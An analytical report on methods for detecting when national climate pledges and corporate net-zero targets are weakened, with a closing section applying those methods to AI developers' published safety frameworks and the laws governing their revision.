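A better test might compare governments just above and just below the boundary between two grades, since their pledges would be similar despite the different grades. If a poor grade puts pressure on governments, those just below the boundary should strengthen their next pledge more often than those just above it. With about 40 countries and five grades, very few would be close enough to a boundary, so this test could detect only a large effect.

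## Scoring commitments that have no number

Emissions totals leave out much of what governments promise. A pledge may also contain a date for closing coal plants, a plan to cut fuel subsidies or a procedure for consulting the public. Trackers score such commitments by asking the same questions about every pledge and choosing each answer from a fixed list. This makes long and different documents comparable, but trackers can't record a change that the listed answers don't cover.

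### E3G's four grades

The climate think tank E3G built its tracker around the decision that concluded the global stocktake in 2023. In paragraph 28, governments called on every country to help triple renewable energy capacity, phase down "unabated" coal power (plants that don't capture their carbon dioxide) and transition away from fossil fuels, among other things. For each of these items, analysts read the pledge and choose one of four grades, which E3G's *Methodology* (2025) defines roughly as follows:

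- "Not mentioned": the pledge contains nothing on how the country will act.
- "Mentioned": the pledge describes action but gives no target or date.
- "Quantified": the pledge gives a target or a date.
- "Quantified and stronger": the target or date also goes beyond the country's earlier pledges, or this is its first pledge.

Analysts leave an item blank if it doesn't apply, such as coal in a country that burns none. They also record whether a target depends on foreign support, and they publish the passage behind each grade so that readers can check it. They ignore national laws and energy plans, so a government that dropped a coal date from its pledge would lose a grade even if the date remained in national law.

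By 22 October 2026, E3G's *NDC Energy Commitments Tracker* covered 137 submissions. Its summary reports that 110 of them come from countries that either have no coal or intend to phase it down, but 82 of those 110 are from countries with no coal. Of the 55 submissions from countries with coal, 28 mention a plan to phase it down and only 12 give a timeline.

Some of those 12 are debatable. Australia's pledge cites modelling in which 90% of its coal capacity "could be closed by 2035" under a net-zero scenario, which is a forecast rather than a promise. Nepal's targets cover coal in industry and heating, but the item is about power stations. On fuel subsidies, E3G also gives the "quantified" grade to a government that mentions its membership of a coalition developing national phase-out strategies. A country can therefore earn that grade without setting a date, and E3G finds that no pledge contains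 one.

### Mauritius's coal phase-out

Mauritius revised its pledge in 2021 and submitted a new one in September 2025. The table compares the earlier targets, as summarised in UNFCCC's *Country overview* (2022), with the new ones (Republic of Mauritius, 2025). The last row applies E3G's scale to the coal commitment in both versions, although E3G grades only pledges with plans up to 2035.

| | 2021 pledge | 2025 pledge |
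|---|---|---|
| Coal | End all use before 2030 | End use in electricity production by 2035 |
| Renewable energy | 60% by 2030 | 60% by 2035 |
| Emissions | 40% below business as usual in 2030 | 40% below business as usual in 2035 |
| Coal grade | "Quantified and stronger", if the date was new | "Quantified" |

The new coal commitment is weaker in two ways. The date is at least five years later, and the wording no longer covers coal that factories burn for heat. The emissions target also seems weaker. It is still a 40% cut, but the baseline has risen from about 6.9 million tonnes to about 7.4 million. If both baselines cover the same sources, this raises the emissions allowed by 7%, from 4.1 million tonnes to 4.4 million. The government nevertheless writes that the pledge "enhances its climate ambition".

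The new coal date correctly falls short of the top grade on E3G's scale. But a government that had repeated its old date would also get "quantified", so the grade doesn't show the delay. In its commentary, E3G names three countries that lowered an energy goal. Barbados moved its goal of a fossil-fuel-free economy from 2030 to 2040, Niue postponed a renewable electricity target by ten years, and Zimbabwe did the same with a solar target. E3G doesn't list Mauritius there, but credits it with a commitment to build no new coal plants.

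The later date has some justification. Only 18% of the country's electricity came from renewable sources in 2024, so the old targets were probably out of reach. The government blames high costs, limited land and a weak grid, among other things, and has started a programme to convert plants that burn coal and sugarcane waste to run entirely on biomass. The Republic of Mauritius' *Inputs for ‘Belém Mission to 1.5’* calls the new emissions target "realistic". A scorer could reasonably conclude that Mauritius now promises less but is more likely to deliver it. A single grade would hide one of these two findings.

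### Climate Watch's yes-or-no record

Climate Watch, the World Resources Institute's data platform, compares each pledge directly with the previous one. According to its method, Climate Watch (2023), coders first record whether the pledge has changed at all. They then answer yes or no to whether the government has:

- strengthened or added an emissions target
- strengthened or added a target for a particular sector, such as a share of renewable energy
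- strengthened or added policies and actions
- strengthened the section on adaptation
- provided additional information that makes the pledge clearer.

None of these questions lets a coder record that a government weakened or deleted something. A "no" could mean that the government left its policies unchanged, weakened them or removed them. If a government deletes six policies and adds one, the coder can still answer "yes" for policies and actions. For Mauritius, a coder could credit the 2035 emissions target as an addition but would have nowhere to enter the delayed coal date.

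Totals based on these answers can therefore show how many governments strengthened some part of their pledges, but not how many weakened one. If every government improved one policy and abandoned two others, Climate Watch's count would show improvement by every government.

A better form would offer five answers for each commitment: added, strengthened, unchanged, weakened and removed. The coder would have to list everything in the old pledge and look for each item in the new one, because someone who reads only the new text can easily miss what was removed. The coder would also have to judge whether each removal makes the pledge weaker or stronger, since a government that removes a plan for new gas plants has strengthened its pledge.

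### Required information and retained coverage

Governments have agreed on what information each pledge should contain, including its reference year, the sectors and gases it covers, and why the government considers it fair and ambitious. No official body checks whether they supply it. Governance Platform's *NDC Transparency Check* (2020) lets outsiders check with a four-column table. An assessor lists the required items in one column and marks each as "yes", "partly", "no" or "not applicable" in the next. The other two columns explain what counts as an answer and record what the pledge contains.

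Assessors give credit only for explicit statements. If a pledge has a 2030 target but doesn't state the length of its time frame, they mark that information as missing, even if a reader could work it out. This leaves less room for generous readings. Assessors still need some judgment, especially in the sections on fairness and ambition, so using more than one assessor is recommended.

One item in the table concerns paragraph 31 of decision 1/CP.21, which governments adopted alongside the Paris Agreement. Under this paragraph, countries should strive to include all categories of human-caused emissions and removals in their pledges. Once a pledge includes a source of emissions, later pledges must continue to include it. Governments must explain why they leave out any category.

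Suppose a country's first pledge covers energy and farming but not waste. The government has to explain why it left out waste, and its next pledge may add waste but must still cover energy and farming. A scorer can check this by comparing the sectors listed in the two pledges, without forecasts or emissions data, which makes it the simplest test of backsliding for any part of a pledge.

But the rule protects only coverage. A government can keep agriculture in its pledge and set a much weaker target for it. It can also delete policies, as Brazil did with its forest commitments in 2020, as long as the target still covers the emissions those policies addressed.

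The Transparency Check doesn't quite test compliance with the rule either. To earn a "yes", a government has to compare its coverage with that of its previous pledge and explain any exclusions. A government that broke the rule by dropping farming would still earn a "yes" if it admitted the change and gave a reason.

Instituto Talanoa adapted the check to judge changes in Brazil's 2023 pledge by adding verdicts such as "positive change" and "neutral". It welcomed the fixed ceilings and noted Brazil's confirmation that the pledge still covered the same gases. But it found no account of public consultation and no evidence that ambition had grown since 2015.

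### Tracing the stocktake's calls

E3G treats each energy item in the stocktake decision as equally important. A team from the French research institute IDDRI and Germany's Wuppertal Institute instead began by asking how strongly governments had worded each request. Pérez Català, Brandemann and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from GST1 and latest NDCs*, ranked the decision's verbs by the pressure they put on countries:

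| Verbs | Strength | Example from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decides, shall | Obligation | None among the passages studied |
| Requests, calls on, should | Strong encouragement | Phase down coal power |
| Encourages, invites | Voluntary suggestion | Protect oceans and coasts |
| Notes, emphasizes | No instruction | Sustainable lifestyles |

The team then searched seven countries' pledges for keywords from eleven paragraphs of the decision. It recorded whether each pledge cited a given paragraph or only covered its topic. It also distinguished general statements from policies and quantified targets.

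All seven pledges mention the stocktake, but only four cite any of the eleven paragraphs. The results did not confirm the researchers' idea that strongly worded requests might receive more substantial answers. Policies were most common for renewable energy, transport, oceans and sustainable lifestyles, though the requests on the last two use some of the weakest verbs. The request to phase down coal uses a strong verb, but the team found only one policy for it, in China's pledge. Governments seem to have answered the requests that were easiest to meet, though seven pledges are too few to be sure.

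The team calls much of what it found "superficial alignment", because governments might have covered the same topics without any stocktake. To check, a researcher would have to run the same searches on the previous pledges and count only what is new.

Keyword searches can also pick up the opposite of what a scorer is looking for. In Indonesia's pledge, the only passage the team could find on moving away from fossil fuels describes new oil refineries that will "upscale production", along with plants for biofuels. Nigeria's pledge refers explicitly to all eleven paragraphs, more than any other in the study, yet Nigeria also promises to use more natural gas (Dunne, 2025, *Only a third of national climate pledges support ‘transition away’*).

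A scorer can catch such cases by including a category for pledges that move in the wrong direction. Carbon Brief's *Nearly half of recent climate pledges plan to keep extracting fossil fuels* coded nearly 200 pledges from two rounds by fossil fuel producers, with one category for winding down production and another for continuing or increasing it.

### Disagreement between coders

Trackers can read the same pledges and publish very different results. In October 2025, Dunne found that 23 of 63 pledges supported a transition away from fossil fuels. At about the same time, E3G reported that more than two-thirds explicitly mentioned displacing fossil fuels in electricity.

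Most of that difference arises because Dunne and E3G asked different questions. Dunne counted a pledge only if the government used words such as "transition" or "phase out" about fossil fuels when describing its own actions. "Reducing" or "replacing" them was not enough, nor was a promise to move to renewable energy. E3G asked only about electricity and accepted a wider range of wording.

Coal statistics vary for the same reason. *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025), from the American climate policy organisation C2ES, reports that 59% of the pledges available that August did not mention the coal phase-down. Countries without coal have little reason to mention it, so they raise that figure. In E3G's summary, the same countries count towards the positive findings.

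Even a single tracker can struggle to apply its own rule. Dunne's list of supportive pledges includes Tuvalu for the sentence "We are steadfast in our transition to 100% renewable energy", which doesn't mention fossil fuels. It also includes Barbados for its goal of a fossil-fuel-free economy by 2040. E3G cites the same goal as an example of lowered ambition, because the previous pledge set the date at 2030. Both descriptions are accurate, but only E3G compared the two pledges.

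Having two people code each pledge separately shows how reliable the answers are, but the raw rate of agreement can mislead. In E3G's tracker, 93% of pledges mention expanding renewable energy. Two coders who guessed at random, each answering yes 93% of the time, would agree on 87% of pledges (0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87). Researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

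If the coders agreed on 95% of pledges, kappa would be about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coding therefore looks much less reliable by kappa than by the raw agreement rate.

### Longer pledges and wider coverage

Because these methods look for statements, a longer pledge tends to score better. Climate Watch's coders can mark the adaptation section as strengthened if a government adds information about climate trends or explains the obstacles it faces, even if it doesn't promise to do anything more.

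The UNFCCC draws similar conclusions in its 2025 synthesis of 64 countries' pledges. It found that 88% of these pledges discuss children and young people, up from 61% of the same countries' previous pledges, and usually in more detail. In its view, this reflects "a stronger commitment to meaningful inclusion". That may be true, but governments could also have learned which topics reviewers look for.

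The secretariat judges quality mainly by coverage. In the new pledges, 89% of countries set targets for their whole economy, up from 81%. The secretariat presents this as progress in "quality, credibility and economic coverage". UNDP (2025), the UN's development agency, described the new pledges as "demonstrating strong progression".

The increase in coverage from 81% to 89% amounts to about five countries. The group's promised emissions for 2035 are only 6% below the level its earlier pledges implied for 2030. The promised pace of cuts hardly changed: by the secretariat's central estimates, emissions would fall by about 1.1% a year between 2019 and 2030 and 1.2% a year between 2030 and 2035.

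Wider coverage is still worth having because it prevents a government from meeting its target while emissions rise in a sector the target omits. Under the rule on retained coverage, the improvement should also last. But wider coverage can accompany a weaker target. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes and pledges a 20% cut in sectors that emit 60 million of them. If emissions from the other sectors stay the same, the total falls to 88 million. A new pledge to cut emissions across the whole economy by 10% would allow 90 million.

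In a study of 20 pledges, Germany's environment agency scored increased ambition, comprehensiveness, plans for implementation and transparency separately (Umweltbundesamt 2021). On that approach, the country in the example would gain points for comprehensiveness and none for ambition.

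## Finding and classifying changes to corporate net-zero targets

Governments submit their climate pledges to a public registry, so a scorer can compare the old text with the new. Companies have no such registry. A company can overwrite a web page or leave a target out of its next annual report, and later readers will see only the newest version. A tracker therefore has to detect that a corporate target has changed before judging whether it has become weaker.

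In *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, Helen Tatlow (2026), who leads the data work at the Net Zero Tracker, argues that most companies have been free to revise their climate targets without explaining what changed or why because there are few binding rules. Companies must follow strict accounting standards when they report their finances, but most countries have nothing similar for climate targets.

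### Comparing dated copies

The most dependable way to find a change is to keep dated copies of a company's publications and compare them line by line. It also helps to break each target into the same fields. The Net Zero Tracker, for example, records the end target and its year, any interim targets, the gases and scopes covered, the planned use of carbon credits and whether the company has published a plan. Volunteers working in several languages collect this information from public sources, with some help from web scraping.

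Suppose a company's website said in March 2025, "We will cut emissions across scopes 1, 2 and 3 by 50% by 2030, from 2019 levels." A year later it says, "We aim to cut our operational emissions by 50% by 2030." The percentage and the date are the same, but scope 3 and the base year are gone, and "will" has become "aim to". These two copies of the page show only that the company made the change sometime that year. A tracker that saved a copy every month could date it more precisely.

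The tracker also has to check whether the missing parts have moved to another document. In mid-2025, Straub and colleagues could no longer find the net-zero targets of Starbucks and the food company Olam International, but they left open whether the companies had dropped or reframed them. Existing targets can also look like new commitments in a tracker's totals. The Net Zero Tracker found targets it had previously missed when it recruited more coders and searched in more languages.

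In July 2026 the Net Zero Tracker released a dataset of how net-zero targets have changed since 2015. So far it covers only the targets themselves, but it gives researchers a record of earlier targets that companies cannot edit.

### Six weakened targets

Tatlow describes six companies that weakened or dropped their targets. The table shows what each company changed, where it disclosed the change and what wording it used.

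| Company | Change | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Dropped a 45% cut in carbon intensity by 2035; changed the 2030 cut from 20% to 15–20% | Small print on page 49 of its sustainability report | Listed the previous targets for comparison |
| Tractor Supply | Dropped all its climate targets | A news report, as the last of five points | "Withdraw our carbon emission goals" |
| UBS | Moved a target from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of its sustainability report | "Replaced" |
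| Wells Fargo | Dropped its scope 3 targets | A dropdown section on its website | "Discontinued", "adjusting" |
| HSBC | Moved net zero for its operations, travel and supply chain from 2030 to 2050, with a 40% cut by 2030 | Its website | "Revisited" |
| Volvo | Changed its 2030 cut from 75% to 65–75% | A press release | "Adjustment" |

Only Tractor Supply used a word that clearly meant it was giving something up. A search for "weakened" or "reduced" would have found none of these changes. But Tatlow chose the six cases to illustrate common tactics, so they don't show how often companies hide a revision.

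The changes fall into five types:

- **A lower number.** HSBC replaced net zero in 2030 with a 40% cut. The size of this change is hard to calculate, because a company can reach net zero partly by paying for removals. If HSBC had planned to cut its own emissions by half and balance the rest, it would now be promising ten percentage points less of its own cuts, and no removals by 2030.
- **A single figure turned into a range.** Shell and Volvo can both say that their old figure is still in their target, but only the weaker end is binding. For Volvo, this raises the emissions allowed in 2030 from 25% of the starting level to 35%, an increase of 40%. For Shell, it raises the allowed carbon intensity from 80% to 85%, an increase of about 6%.
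- **A later date.** UBS delayed its target by ten years and HSBC delayed net zero by twenty.
- **A narrower scope.** Wells Fargo dropped scope 3. For a bank, this includes the emissions of the businesses it lends to, which are usually far larger than those of its offices.
- **Full withdrawal.** Tractor Supply dropped everything. Shell also withdrew its 2035 target completely while keeping one for 2030.

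The Net Zero Tracker also looks for commitments that companies have turned into aspirations. This change is easy to miss because all the numbers in the target can stay the same.

A revision can combine several types of change, as HSBC's did, so a tracker should record each change separately. The type doesn't indicate how serious a change is, since a ten-year delay matters far more than a one-year delay.

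Tatlow recommends five practices that would make changes easier to find:

1. Put a one-page summary at the front of each sustainability report, with the main facts about the targets and any material changes since the last report.
2. Explain in plain language what has changed and why.
3. Use the same terms for revisions every year.
4. Keep earlier versions of the targets publicly available.
5. Give a change as much visibility as the original announcement.

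Shell partly followed the fourth practice by printing its old targets, but only on page 49. Volvo announced its change prominently, in a press release, but called the weaker target an adjustment. The fourth practice would help trackers most, because an outsider with the old version can find a change even if the company describes it badly or doesn't mention it.

### The Net Zero Tracker's criteria

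Straub and colleagues list the Net Zero Tracker's eight criteria for a credible target, which draw on recommendations from a UN expert group, the standards body ISO and the UN-backed Race to Zero campaign:

- The company has formally adopted the target.
- The target year is 2050 or earlier.
- There is an interim target.
- A published plan explains how the company will meet both the interim and the long-term target.
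- The company reports on its progress every year.
- It states how it will use carbon credits and under what conditions.
- The target covers all greenhouse gases.
- The target covers scopes 1, 2 and 3.

By September 2025, 1,935 of the 4,083 governments and companies in the database had a net-zero target or something similar, such as a promise of carbon neutrality, up from 769 in December 2020. The number of large listed companies with such a target rose from 417 to 1,245, but only 90 of them (7%) met all the minimum requirements. Companies often left out gases other than carbon dioxide or parts of their supply chain, and many did not explain how they would use carbon credits.

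Growth in net-zero targets had stopped by the time Net Zero Tracker published *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* in November 2026. The report counts 1,926 targets, and 92% of the governments and companies had the same or a similar target status as a year earlier. The share of listed companies with a target rose from 63% to 64% because the tracker was following 30 fewer companies. The number with a target rose only from 1,245 to 1,246.

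The share of company targets that meet the minimum requirements rose from 7% to 11%. Some of this increase may not be progress, because the 2026 edition refers to seven criteria while the 2025 edition lists eight, and the two percentages may not use the same list. The share of companies with a plan rose from 69% to 78% in a year. Scope 3 is still a common weakness. According to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026), 93% of company targets cover scopes 1 and 2, but only 48% fully cover scope 3.

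These criteria are useful for spotting empty promises but poor at detecting weakened ones, because most of them depend only on whether a pledge includes a given element. A company could lower its interim target from a 50% cut to a 20% cut and still meet the criterion for having one. HSBC's new target still has an end date no later than 2050 and a cut for 2030, so HSBC would not lose a point for either. A company that already fails one criterion can also weaken its target in other ways without changing whether it passes overall.

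### Why the total can rise while targets weaken

A tally counts a company once if it has any net-zero target. If ten companies delay net zero from 2040 to 2050 and one new company sets a target, the tally rises by one.

Straub and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 30 largest food and agriculture companies. Between January and July 2025, their total number of climate targets rose from 104 to 106, but the targets moved further into the future.

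| End date of target | Added | Removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2029 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 2030–2034 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 2040–2044 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| 2050 | 15 | 3 | +12 |

The companies lost 14 targets due by 2034 and gained 18 due in 2040 or later. The total rose by only two, so they must also have lost two with other end dates. Some of the new long-term targets were more detailed than the old ones. But a company can have several targets for the same year, such as net zero and a separate cut in farming emissions, so the additions partly reflect how companies divide up their commitments.

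Losing a near-term target can greatly increase a company's total emissions. For example, a company might emit 100 units in 2025 and promise to halve its annual emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. If it meets both targets with steady cuts, it will emit 875 units over the 25 years. If it drops the 2030 target, emits 100 units a year until 2040 and then cuts steadily to zero by 2050, it will emit 2,000. The tally counts both cases the same because the company has a 2050 net-zero target in each.

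The London School of Economics (LSE) reports a similar imbalance in a study of more than 550 companies. The share of companies whose long-term targets fit a 1.5°C path rose from 9% in 2020 to 30%. But around three-quarters of the companies still failed to align with the Paris goals in the short and medium term.

In 2026 the Net Zero Tracker's first "Back-Tracking" analysis compared the long-term and interim targets of the world's 50 largest listed companies over time. It suggests that more of them are weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them, and that most of the negative changes date from 2024 or later. Banks, other financial companies, and oil and gas companies made many of these changes. These results are compatible with the finding that 92% of companies kept a similar status, since a company can weaken its target a lot without losing its status. But the 50 largest companies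 may not be typical of the other 1,900. The tracker plans to release a tool in early 2027 for following such changes.

### Retreat or correction

When a company cuts its target, critics usually call it a retreat. Others think many companies are correcting promises that were never credible.

Oil companies provide some of the best evidence of retreat. Energy Live News' *Oil and gas majors slipping further from Paris targets warns report* covers a study by the think tank Carbon Tracker, which found that producers had weakened their emissions goals, raised production targets and made new investments in fossil fuels. Shell also left the expert advisory group of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) because the company rejected standards that rule out new fossil fuel exploration.

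Banks have moved in the same direction. A dozen North American banks, and later HSBC and Barclays, left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with net zero. The remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's rules, partly to attract banks from countries with less ambitious climate targets, but Common Dreams now describes the alliance as defunct. If the banks had objected only to strict rules, loosening them should have kept more banks in, although political pressure in the United States may have made any membership unattractive.

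*Companies are not ditching net zero*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, counters that companies are mainly withdrawing claims of carbon neutrality that they could not support. Courts and regulators have become less tolerant of misleading green claims, and several companies now prefer cutting their own emissions to buying offsets. Straub and colleagues saw some of this in the food industry, where companies dropped vague targets or replaced them with clearer plans. They also cite a review by the accounting firm PwC in which nearly 85% of companies had kept or strengthened their targets.

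Some targets were also based on forecasts that turned out to be wrong. The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally* quotes Shargiil Bashir, chief sustainability officer at First Abu Dhabi Bank, as saying that what banks thought achievable in 2021 was very different from what they know today. This is plausible because a bank's emissions depend heavily on what its borrowers do, although a bank can also choose its borrowers.

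The evidence on each side mostly covers different companies. The PwC figure comes from companies that disclose their climate data, and it combines those that strengthened their targets with those that left them unchanged. Oil companies and banks could still be retreating seriously even if the figure is right. The oil companies' behaviour also does little to explain why a food company dropped a target for 2025.

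To tell a retreat from a correction, a tracker can look at several things:

- What replaced the old target. A company that exchanges a vague promise of carbon neutrality for a specific cut in its own emissions is probably correcting itself. Tractor Supply withdrew all its targets, which is much harder to describe as a correction.
- What the company is investing in. If it lowers its emissions target and plans to produce more oil in the same year, it has changed its business plan as well as its forecast.
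- How similar companies are doing. If most of them are on course for a comparable target, the target was achievable. If nearly all of them are missing it for the same reason, such as a technology that arrived late, the company's explanation is more convincing.
- When the problem appeared. A company that reported the same obstacle for several years before revising its target is more believable than one that had just said it was on track.

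The direction of other changes can also help distinguish corrections from retreat. If companies were only correcting mistakes, some would find that their targets had been too easy and raise them. The Net Zero Tracker found more weakening than strengthening among the largest companies, which is some evidence of retreat but not conclusive, because companies may have made mostly overoptimistic promises when net-zero targets were fashionable.

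A tracker should classify a change before explaining the reason for it. Volvo's new 2030 target allows more emissions than the old one, even if the old figure of 75% was never realistic. The tracker should record the target as weaker and note separately that the change may be a correction, so that readers can still see the weakening when the company has a good excuse.

### The Science Based Targets initiative's rules

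SBTi's rules on when a company must recalculate or review its targets give trackers a fixed standard for some revisions. SBTi published Version 2.0 of its main standard in June 2026. According to its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document* (2026), the new version takes effect on 31 January 2027, and companies may still submit targets under Version 1.3.1 until 31 January 2028.

| | Version 1.3.1, now in force | Version 2.0, from January 2027 |
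|---|---|---|
| Base year | A historical year | Usually the most recent year with full data, renewed every cycle |
| Periodic review | Mandatory every five years | An assessment at the end of each five-year target |
| Between reviews | Significant changes trigger a recalculation | Companies keep checking for changes that could make a target fail the standard |
| Long-term scope 3 target | Required for net zero | Optional |

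Under Version 1.3.1, SBTi's validation company checks a target again after a mandatory recalculation. A newly validated target also restarts the five-year review period, according to DGB Group's *SBTi rolls out guidance for mandatory review of corporate green targets*. A company that replaces its target in the fourth year therefore has another five years until its next mandatory review.

SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) sets out when a company must recalculate its base-year emissions. During the five-year cycle, the company must consider mergers, acquisitions, sales of business units and activities that move from one scope to another. At the end of the cycle, it must also consider better data, new methods and errors. If these together change base-year emissions in any one scope by 5% or more, the company must recalculate and submit the new figures for review. The reviewers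 then decide whether its existing target still meets the standard. The company must also publish the recalculation and the reasons for it, and larger companies need an independent check of the new figures.

Selling a business unit can make a target easier to meet unless the company recalculates its base-year emissions. For example, a company that emitted 100 units in its base year promises a 40% cut, which allows 60. It then sells a factory that emitted 30. Without a recalculation, it could meet the target by cutting its remaining emissions from 70 units to 60, or only 14%. If it recalculates, the base year falls to 70 units and the target allows 42. The seller then gets no credit for shedding emissions that may continue under the factory's new owner.

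The 5% threshold applies to the cumulative effect, so a company can't avoid it by making several small deals. Three acquisitions that each add 2% would together require a recalculation.

Changes based on new data are harder to classify, because a higher base-year figure can loosen a percentage target, as it did for Brazil. SBTi's rules at least require the company to disclose the recalculation and have someone else check the target. But the timing is awkward, because companies consider new data at the end of the cycle, when they also find out whether they met their target.

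SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* says that companies pursue targets on a "best-efforts basis" and can set new ones even if they have fallen short. Under Version 2.0, each cycle also starts from a new base year, which can make a missed target hard to see. Suppose a company promised to cut emissions from 100 units in 2025 to 60 in 2030, but reached only 80. Its next target starts from 80. A straight line from there to zero in 2050 allows 60 units in 2035, while a line from the promised 60 would allow 45. The company could truthfully announce a new 25% cut without mentioning that it would reach 60 units five years late. The end-of-cycle assessment should reveal the miss, so a tracker needs to read it alongside the new target.

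The standard has also become less demanding in places. A company that moves to Version 2.0 may drop its long-term scope 3 target and still have its other targets validated. SBTi publishes a list of changes and explains each one, which is more than most companies do. But the list classifies changes only as "new" or "modified existing approach", with no label for relaxed requirements. Trackers therefore can't assume that a revalidated target is as strong as before.

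Finally, a tracker has to separate targets from promises to set them. SBTi's *Target dashboard* lists both companies with validated targets and companies that have only committed to developing them. In 2024 SBTi marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Walmart, as "removed" because they had not submitted targets in time. The label shows that a commitment has lapsed, but not whether the company gave up, missed a deadline or kept its own target outside the scheme. It is still more informative than deleting the entry, because later readers can see that a commitment once existed.

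## Which of these methods work for AI safety frameworks

Under the Paris Agreement, each new pledge should go beyond the last. AI developers have never agreed to anything like this for their safety frameworks. The closest they have come is a clause in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). In it, sixteen companies noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to publish any such change and their reasons. A company could therefore abandon half its safeguards and still keep this promise, as long as it published the change and explained why.

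The companies also agreed to keep investing in their ability to manage risks and to take account of emerging best practice. These promises suggest gradual improvement, but they don't require each version of a framework to be at least as strong as the last. The companies also don't have to promise more in a later round. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists only one update since publication, to add signatories.

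A scorer can therefore report that a framework has become weaker, but usually can't say that the developer broke a rule by weakening it. Whether the developer disclosed and explained the change is a separate question, and the Seoul signatories did make a promise about that.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and New York have almost the same rules on revisions. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further, but it is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

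| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | When a developer signs |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
| After a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Write a changelog for every update and send the update to the AI Office within five business days |
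| Required content | Ten topics | The same ten topics, "in detail" | "At least state-of-the-art" |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, places no legal duty on countries to achieve the cuts they pledge, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out.

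But California's duty applies to the current version of the framework, so a developer that expects to break a promise can remove it first. The section doesn't define a "material" change, so the developer is also the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

New York's demand for detail should give scorers more text to compare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law covers developers who make their models available in the state, even if they are headquartered elsewhere. The bill text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to review their frameworks every year but update them only "as appropriate". Summaries can make this duty sound stricter, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* does when it describes a duty to update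 frameworks every year.

The European code comes closest to a duty of progression. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text, under which developers must keep their frameworks at least state-of-the-art. This standard rises as practice in the field improves, though it could also fall if the leading developers all dropped the same safeguard. Developers must also assess whether they have followed their frameworks and record any failures, which a comparison of texts would not reveal. However, the code's measures on updates require developers to share the changelog only with the AI Office, so outside scorers may not see it.

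### Dated copies and line-by-line comparison

Keeping dated copies of each framework and comparing them line by line is the climate method that transfers best to AI safety. It requires no common unit or forecast, and only twelve frameworks have been published, so one small team can read every version in full.

It is also necessary because developers' own accounts of their changes can be incomplete. OpenAI published a twelve-item changelog with the second version of its framework. Zhu found that the list omits a footnote about models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling (training a new model on the outputs of) another model. Under the footnote, these derived models ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original model is below the "High" threshold. xAI published no account when it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

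Zhu records whether a change weakens the framework separately from whether the developer announced it, so that openness isn't mistaken for strength. For example, OpenAI announced a change that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, and Zhu still classes this as a weakening. Renumbering the capability levels without altering what they require is not a material change.

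Developers can make this work easier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) publicly lists safety goals the company has completed or meaningfully modified, with the date it set each goal and the original deadline. This is close to what Tatlow recommends for corporate climate targets. An independent copy is still worth having because the company controls the archive.

Redactions are harder to deal with. Californian developers may remove passages from the published framework to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Outsiders can't tell if a developer weakens a rule in a redacted passage, but the EU's AI Office could, because it receives unredacted versions.

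### Coverage and conditions

Scorers can judge AI frameworks by the climate rule that new pledges keep covering what earlier ones covered and explain any exclusions. They would list the risks, safeguards and types of model in the old version, then look for each one in the new version. If an item is missing, they would check whether the developer explained why.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks provides nine elements to start from, such as protecting model weights and setting a schedule for tests, but it records only whether each element is present. OpenAI's footnote would keep all nine but narrow the set of models that need extra safeguards, much as a company can keep its net-zero date after dropping scope 3. The list therefore also has to include who and what each promise covers. California's ten topics make it somewhat harder for a developer to drop a whole subject, but the developer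 could still write much less about each one.

Scoring conditional and unconditional parts separately also works for AI frameworks. Conditions in climate pledges usually add effort, such as a larger cut if foreign finance arrives, but conditions about other companies in AI frameworks often reduce it. Suppose a developer promises external testing of every new model, then adds that it may skip the tests if a rival has released a similar model without them. The original promise is still there word for word, but all of the testing now depends on what rivals do.

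Capability thresholds are conditions too, but scorers should treat them as part of the basic promise. They depend on the developer's own model, so the developer can't use them to justify doing less because of other companies' behaviour.

### What the developer already does

The additionality test works well for AI safety frameworks when there is evidence of what the developer already does. California law now provides some of this evidence by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. If a developer's last five reports all describe external tests, a new promise to run such tests adds little.

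A promise to continue an existing practice may still have legal value. California's law requires large developers to follow the practices they write into their frameworks. A scorer should record that the promise doesn't change what the developer does now but makes the practice harder to stop. The same law gives cautious developers a reason to promise less than they do, a pattern Dubash sees in India's and China's climate pledges.

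A developer's own confidence can also help show how ambitious a target is. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed, so the goal clearly went beyond existing practice. Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early, but early completion alone does not show that a target was easy.

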